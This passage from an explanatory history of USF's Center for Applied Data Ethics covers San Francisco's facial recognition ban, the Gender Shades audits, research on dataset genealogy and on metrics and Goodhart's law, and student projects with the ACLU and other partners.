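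San Francisco's Board of Supervisors had approved the ban on May 14, 2019, six months before the workshop, making the city the first in the US to bar its police and other departments from using facial recognition. Fortune (2019) reported that the review that led to the law began with a 2009 incident in which a license-plate reader misidentified Denise Green's car as stolen and police forced her to her knees at gunpoint. The city paid $500,000 to settle the resulting lawsuits. The law also required public oversight of other surveillance technology and allowed private lawsuits if the city failed to correct a violation within 30 days of being notified.

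The ban was still in force in October 2025, according to *A move to undermine SF's law that controls police surveillance* (2025), published by the local news site 48 Hills. But the rules around it had become much looser. In September 2022, the board voted 7–4 for a trial that let police watch live video from private cameras for up to 24 hours with the owner's permission, Axios reported in *What your supervisor thinks about police surveillance* (2022).

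Voters made a larger change in March 2024, when they passed Proposition E. Police can now use a new surveillance technology for up to a year before the San Francisco Board of Supervisors acts, and can continue after that unless the board passes an ordinance to stop them. In October 2024, for example, police began a pilot of GPS tags that officers fire at vehicles. The board did not approve the *Police Surveillance Technology Policy for Electronic Location Tracking Devices* until April 2026.

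The police have also evaded the ban itself. They admitted six violations and blamed most of them on two officers, according to Biometric Update. Hofer's nonprofit, Secure Justice, thinks there were many more. KALW's *A recent lawsuit claims SFPD is violating facial recognition bans* (2024) reports that the nonprofit sued the city in July 2024, alleging that officers had asked police in neighboring Daly City and a regional intelligence center to run searches for them.

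Supervisor Matt Dorsey proposed limiting such lawsuits in October 2025, calling them "baseless but costly." EFF, a digital rights group, objected that officials are often reluctant to expose their colleagues, and that residents need a chance of recovering attorney fees in order to sue. Bultman (2026) reported in *Provision in Megabill Could Lead to More Surveillance in SF* that the board was due to consider a large bill in July 2026 with another provision to reduce oversight.

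By mid-2026 Hofer was still suing the city, and 48 Hills' *What happened to SF's privacy culture?* called the ban ineffectual. That may be too strong, since Secure Justice could not have sued over violations without the ban. Proposition E is harder to reconcile with Thomas's first principle, because San Francisco did consult its residents and a majority voted to give the police more freedom. Chris Larsen, a wealthy donor to police surveillance, helped fund the campaign, but listening to a community doesn't guarantee that it will ask for less surveillance.

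### Gender Shades and the seminars

The Center's first seminar, on August 19, 2019, had also been about facial recognition. Deborah Raji, then a research fellow at the Partnership on AI, spoke after introductions by Uminsky, Thomas and Newmark. According to the University of San Francisco Data Science Speaker Series' *CADE Data Ethics Seminar*, she discussed how to make an audit "actionable," so that a company changes its behavior after outsiders find bias in its product. An algorithmic audit is an outside test of a deployed system that measures how its errors affect different groups.

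Raji's case study was *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that classifies a person's gender from a photograph. They used pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and compared the errors by gender and skin type. The highest error rate was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men, a gap that a single overall accuracy figure would mostly have hidden.

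Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* (2019), after all three companies had released new versions. Their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group. The contrast suggests that naming companies publicly made them improve, although the sample was only five companies and the ones named were not chosen at random.

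The audits have two limits when applied to policing. Guessing gender is a different task from matching a face to a police database, so the error rates do not directly apply to police searches. A more accurate system can also be a more effective surveillance tool. IBM responded to the criticism by building a more diverse set of face images, which Irina Raicu of Santa Clara University used as an ethics exercise at the workshop. Shin and the other participants found that the image set raised serious privacy problems of its own. A ban avoids both limits, but the city also gives up any legitimate uses the technology might have.

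Two more speakers followed Raji that autumn. Alkhatib argued that people serious about ethics and justice must understand the history and culture in which a technology operates. Brian Brackeen, the founder of Kairos, had publicly refused to sell facial recognition to law enforcement. He discussed racial bias in the technology and his later work funding founders from underrepresented groups.

By spring 2021 the program had moved online and covered topics well beyond policing. The center announced six sessions between February 12 and May 7. J. Khadijah Abdurahman was to speak on predictive analytics in what she called the "family regulation system," a critical term for child welfare. Sam Robertson and Devansh Saxena were to cover algorithms that assign students to schools and guide child-welfare decisions. Jasmine McNealy, Angelika Strohmayer and Xiaowei Wang were to discuss harm from prototypes,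 design with communities, and data in China. Cennydd Bowles had the last session, on akrasia, or acting against one's better judgment.

### Evidence of influence

There is little sign that these events changed any law. San Francisco passed its ban before the Center opened, and Hofer and Hepner came to the workshop because they had already worked on it. Thomas reported that *Gender Shades* had featured in lawsuits, bans and bills, but that influence came from the research itself, which Raji's seminar publicized. The study has remained useful to campaigners. According to ID Tech, Secure Justice's 2024 lawsuit cites error rates of up to 35% for darker-skinned women from a 2018 study, and these figures match those in *Gender Shades*.

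The best account of how the workshop affected a participant comes from Hongsup Shin, a data scientist in industry who had hesitated to register because he knew little about policy. He was already documenting his team's models and datasets and asking colleagues to review his code and results, and he doesn't credit the workshop with any of that. But it did change his view of his duty to his city. When an attendee asked Joh what ordinary people could do about police technology, she asked how many city council meetings he had been to, and Shin concluded that he had neglected that duty himself. In January 2020, he proposed that small groups of technology workers advise local governments and eventually join civilian oversight committees, which is close to the collaboration Thomas had hoped for.

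## Research fellows, papers and partner projects

The Center accepted applicants from any discipline for its year-long research fellowships and wanted research with practical impact. One member of the first cohort started in January 2020 and the other two in June. Thomas listed their fields as bioethics, public policy, anthropology, computer science, data privacy and political philosophy.

Alkhatib was already known in human-computer interaction. *Street-Level Algorithms*, which he wrote with his Stanford adviser, Michael Bernstein, won a best paper award in 2019 at CHI, the field's main conference. Amironesei was a philosopher who wrote his dissertation on biopower, Michel Foucault's term for the management of the life of populations. He had chaired a research group on algorithms and politics at the University of California, San Diego. Nana Young was a global health bioethicist. In her master's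 thesis, she argued that a government abandons its responsibility when it expects private altruism to supply public goods. She was interested both in whether AI could help poorer countries develop and in how it harms vulnerable people.

Rumman Chowdhury held a separate post as Ethical Entrepreneurship Fellow. At Accenture she had developed the Fairness Tool, which the University of San Francisco calls the first enterprise tool for finding and reducing bias. She then founded Parity, a startup that helped organizations deal with the risks of their AI systems. Parity depended on companies being willing to pay to fix such systems, whereas Alkhatib came to argue that people should sometimes refuse to build or use them.

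### Alkhatib and the abridged map

*Street-Level Algorithms* compared software to the judges, license clerks and foremen who apply general rules to particular people. A clerk who sees that a rule has produced an absurd result can step in, but software can't. Penn HCI, a group at the University of Pennsylvania, still uses the comparison in its course slides. The comparison explains why software decides badly in unusual cases, but not why it meets such cases so often. Alkhatib addressed that question in "To Live in Their Utopia," his paper for CHI in May 2021, with guidance from Thomas, Young and Amironesei.

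He borrowed his answer from *Seeing Like a State*, by the political scientist and anthropologist James Scott. A government can't record everything about the land and people it rules, so officials keep an "abridged map" of the few features they need. This causes harm when they have enough power to change the place to match the map. Scott's example, as VentureBeat summarized it, was the "scientific forestry" of nineteenth-century Europe, in which foresters planted a single species in grids. Yields sometimes rose at first, but productivity fell sharply in the second generation because the foresters' map included timber but not the diversity that kept the forest healthy.

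Alkhatib thought much the same happens with a trained model. Designers use a limited set of data to describe people, and training produces a simplified world in which those data explain everything. When an institution uses the model to make decisions, anyone who doesn't fit looks like an error and has to adapt or accept the penalty. This is what he meant when he wrote that AIs "exhort us to live in their utopia." The phrase is slightly misleading, because the model's power comes from the institution.

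One of his examples was transgender identity. Reading notes on *To Live in their Utopia* (2021) quote his point that when designers ignore it, their system in effect requires trans people to shed an identity they can't shed, while most other people never notice the requirement. For instance, a benefits agency might train fraud-detection software on records in which nearly everyone has kept one legal name. If a trans woman changes hers, the software might flag the mismatch and the agency might stop her payments. If she can't appeal, the agency may record her as a fraudster and use that record to train the next version of the software.

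Better data would prevent some of these mistakes, but Alkhatib did not think it would be enough. An organization that has absurd rules but no power over anyone has to correct those rules, because people can walk away. A police force or a benefits agency is under less pressure to do so. He expected even a carefully built system to drift from reality if the people it misjudged could not complain, overrule it or leave.

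His remedies follow from this diagnosis. He recommended asking, as Stanford AI Lab researcher Pratyusha Kalluri does, whether a system shifts power rather than whether it meets a numerical definition of fairness. He also supported individual refusal and the undermining of oppressive technology. InApps reports that he wanted human review too, which is in some tension with the other remedies because an appeals process can make a bad system tolerable enough to stay in use.

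The paper is a theoretical argument, so it can't establish how often these harms occur or whether software causes more of them than the officials it replaces. Scott's bureaucracies caused harm without machine learning, and a fixed rule can protect people from a prejudiced clerk. The forest is also an imperfect comparison because people can organize, as Oakland's residents did against their city's surveillance center. The theory does predict that if two systems have equally good data, errors should last longer in the one that people can't leave or challenge. A researcher could test this by comparing, for example, similar benefits programs with and without a working appeals process.

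Horning later extended the argument, in *The slovenly wilderness*, to social media feeds and AI image generators, which he thought favored whatever "looks right" to people in power. He also found some hope in Scott's point that rigid plans usually survive because people quietly work around them. He expected new kinds of local know-how to develop around AI systems, though he thought the most vulnerable people would suffer in the meantime.

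### Amironesei and the history of ImageNet

Amironesei studied how the datasets used to train models are made. The obvious example was ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs introduced in 2009. According to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024), it then had over 3 million images in more than 5,000 categories, while commonly used datasets had tens of thousands of images at most. The paper that introduced ImageNet had over 76,000 citations by November 2024.

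The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes how researchers built the image dataset ImageNet. They took its categories from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, and used Google's image search to find candidate pictures. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then checked whether each picture belonged in its category.

In July 2020, Amironesei and five Google researchers proposed a way to study benchmark datasets in *Bringing the People Back In* (Denton, Hanna et al., 2020). They treated the datasets as infrastructure, which people stop noticing once it works for them. A dataset fixes the categories a model can learn, and a popular one also defines what a field counts as progress. They compared benchmark datasets to fruit flies, which biologists study partly because they are cheap and easy to handle. Findings from a convenient subject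 may not carry over to a more complicated one. Researchers also move between universities and companies, and carry their habits into commercial products.

Denton and colleagues took their method, genealogy, from Foucault. It traces how a practice that now seems natural arose from particular choices and circumstances. They planned to read papers and documentation, interview the people who had made and labeled the data, analyze how certain datasets became authoritative, and observe laboratories at work.

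Amironesei and his Google colleagues published their study of ImageNet a year later, in the journal *Big Data & Society*. For *On the genealogy of machine learning datasets* (2021), they used critical discourse analysis, a close reading of texts for what their authors take for granted, on the major writings about ImageNet's creation and impact. They found three themes:

- **Accumulation:** collecting more data is the way to make progress.
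- **Computed meaning:** a computational procedure can establish what an image means.
- **Invisible labor:** some of the work of making the data disappears from view.

The way ImageNet was built illustrates the second and third themes. It is reasonable to ask several workers whether a photograph shows a dog. But Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen, whose earlier investigation of image datasets had inspired the project, found that ImageNet also had categories for people such as "kleptomaniac," which nobody can identify from a photograph. Even if the workers agree on such a label, that doesn't make it accurate. The workers also had to make judgments about every image, but a researcher who downloads the finished dataset sees only the labels.

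Denton and colleagues warned that a common remedy for bias, adding more pictures of underrepresented groups, could expose people who were already heavily surveilled to still more data collection. They wanted dataset makers to state their objectives and explain how they would collect and classify data before gathering any.

The ImageNet study draws on narrower evidence than the program that led to it. It relies on published texts, which show how researchers justified their choices but are a poor guide to disagreements in the laboratory. That is presumably why the 2020 plan included interviews and observation. Because the study examines one influential dataset, it can't establish what the makers of all the others assumed. Proving that an assumption found in a text caused an error in a product takes a technical test, such as the audits in *Gender Shades*.

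The assumption that more data is better went unexamined, but collecting more data was a successful research strategy. *Dive into Deep Learning* credits ImageNet and its annual competition with advancing computer vision, and notes that the largest image datasets now contain billions of images. Success at recognizing objects doesn't justify ImageNet's categories for people, however, and no team could check billions of images by hand.

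### Thomas and Uminsky on metrics

Datasets usually come with a metric for measuring success. In *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, Thomas and Uminsky (2020) examined what happens when people give such metrics too much weight. They started from Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. In the early 1970s, central banks tried to control inflation by targeting monetary measures that had moved reliably with it. In most cases, the relationship broke down once the measure became a target.

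They argued that AI makes the problem worse because training a model already means optimizing for a target. In deep learning, the computer adjusts the model's parameters to reduce a cost function, a single number that usually includes a measure of the model's errors. If that number poorly represents the real goal, optimizing it more efficiently can do more damage.

Most of the paper is a review of cases in which the number and the goal came apart.

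| Goal | What people measured | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Predict strokes | Strokes recorded in medical files | The model largely picked out people who used a lot of health care |
| Satisfy YouTube viewers | Hours watched | Conspiracy videos gained an advantage |
| Treat emergency patients promptly in England | Waiting times | Some hospitals canceled operations or kept patients queuing in ambulances |
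| Reward good teaching | Students' test scores | Teachers and principals in several US states altered scores |
| Grade essays | Length, vocabulary, spelling and grammar | Computer-generated gibberish scored well |
| Build lasting relationships with bank customers | Sales of additional products | Wells Fargo employees opened 3.5 million fraudulent accounts |

The hospitals, teachers and bank employees produced these results without AI, so their cases are good evidence that people game targets but weaker evidence that AI increases the harm. For that second claim, the paper relies mainly on the argument about training. These cases also differ from the stroke study, in which nobody cheated and the model accurately learned the wrong thing.

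Thomas and Uminsky cite a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant that distinguishes four ways a measure can fail. The mildest is statistical. If a video's score is its true value to viewers plus a random error, and both vary around zero in the same way, a video that scores 10 points will have a true value of 5 on average. Choosing high-scoring videos still beats choosing at random. The second failure occurs when a relationship that holds in the normal range breaks down at extremes. In the third, the measure and the goal are correlated, but changing one doesn't affect the other. For example, having a colonoscopy helped to predict a recorded stroke, but canceling the colonoscopy wouldn't prevent one. The fourth is deliberate gaming, such as buying fake reviews. The popular form of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target, is too strong for the statistical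 failure but about right for gaming.

Thomas and Uminsky added that many online metrics come from environments designed to manipulate people. They cited a study of about 11,000 shopping sites, roughly 11% of which used "dark patterns," designs that obstruct or mislead users. A click on such a site is poor evidence of what the customer wanted.

The paper proposes three remedies: using several metrics at once, combining them with qualitative accounts, and involving a range of people in choosing them, especially those whom the decisions will affect most. The law firm Clifford Chance, for instance, stopped basing bonuses only on billable hours and adopted seven criteria, including mentoring and quality of work. Seven criteria are harder to game than one, but the paper doesn't report whether behavior at the firm improved.

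Using several metrics works better for a manager than for a training algorithm. A manager can weigh seven criteria without adding them up, but standard training needs a single cost function. If engineers combine seven measures into a weighted sum, they are again optimizing one number. They can instead keep some measures out of training and use them to decide whether to release the model, but then someone must be willing to reject a model that does well on the main score.

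Metrics can also expose harm, as in Thomas and Uminsky's own example from English hospitals. Officially, 90% of emergency patients were seen within four hours, but only 69% of patients surveyed said they had been. The survey figure, also a metric, revealed the problem with the official one. Error rates for different groups similarly revealed problems with facial analysis software. Thomas and Uminsky accepted that data can correct hunches and did not want to abandon metrics.

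In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), several people responsible for ethics inside technology companies described trying to define metrics for fairness because their employers rewarded work through metrics. One found that any recommendation likely to reduce engagement needed "irrefutable quantitative evidence." Another recalled advice that persuading the chief executive to adopt a leading metric for fairness would change everything. It might, but if a fairness score determined bonuses, employees would be as tempted to game it as any other metric. Many of these workers also found ethics inherently hard to measure. Such companies therefore need Thomas and Uminsky's second remedy, listening to qualitative accounts, more than the others, though it is probably the one they are least inclined to adopt.

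### Shorter essays and Google's dismissal of Gebru

The Center's researchers also wrote for readers outside universities. In "Medicine's Machine Learning Problem," an essay for *Boston Review*, Thomas argued, much as in the stroke example, that patients whose symptoms doctors dismiss may never get the tests that would confirm an illness, so the illness doesn't appear in the records a model learns from. Chowdhury and Mona Sloane of New York University wrote "The Risks of Using AI for Government Work" as governments were rushing to adopt AI during the pandemic.

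In December 2020, Google dismissed Timnit Gebru, who had led its AI ethics team with Margaret Mitchell, after a dispute over a research paper. Google described her departure as a resignation. Thomas listed two responses from the Center that month, Alkhatib's "On Google And Intellectual Freedom" and her own "The Far-Reaching Impact of Dr. Timnit Gebru."

The dismissal was somewhat relevant to the Center's research because Amironesei was collaborating with Google employees at the time. The Center refused corporate donations, but a company can also influence research through coauthors it employs. Nothing suggests that Google interfered with the ImageNet study, which appeared seven months after the dismissal.

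### Projects with outside organizations

The university does not appear to have published the subject or outcome of the Center's first-year project with Airbnb. It has said more about a student project with the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, the other first-year partner, though that project's date is unclear and it may not be the first-year project. According to USF Center for AI & Data Ethics' *Research, Projects & Publications*, the student, Bing Wang, extracted the locations of deaths from Arabic text so that the group could add identifiable records to its data on the Syrian conflict.

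Wang also helped find duplicate records of killings in Sri Lanka. Several sources may report the same death, so analysts have to compare records before they can count the victims. Comparing every pair is impractical for large datasets, because 10,000 records make almost 50 million pairs. Wang wrote software to sort similar records into blocks, so that the next program would compare records only within each block. With 100 equal blocks, 10,000 records would make 495,000 pairs. If two reports of one death land in different blocks, the analysts may count it twice.

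Later students worked with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) on possible discrimination in school suspensions, unequal resources in Oakland's schools and the distribution of COVID-19 vaccines. For a class action over the racial profiling of drivers in Siskiyou, California, two students used computer vision to match police body-camera videos with written reports. They also built models to find signs of pretextual stops, in which an officer uses a minor violation as an excuse to investigate something else. This work let the ACLU's lead investigator review far more footage than was possible by hand. The project does well by Kalluri's test because it gave drivers' lawyers a way to examine the police. But its published description gives no error rates, so it is hard to know how many improper stops the models missed.

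A project in Rwanda ran into the difficulties that Thomas and Uminsky had described. YLabs, a youth development organization, wanted to measure the progress of CyberRwanda, a digital education program meant to improve teenagers' well-being and prospects. Tejaswi Dasari, the student on the project, tracked online engagement and designed dashboards of performance indicators. Different versions of Google Analytics gave inconsistent figures, and the records of which products the teenagers had picked up were incomplete. Even complete data would have measured the teenagers' use of the program more directly than their well-being.
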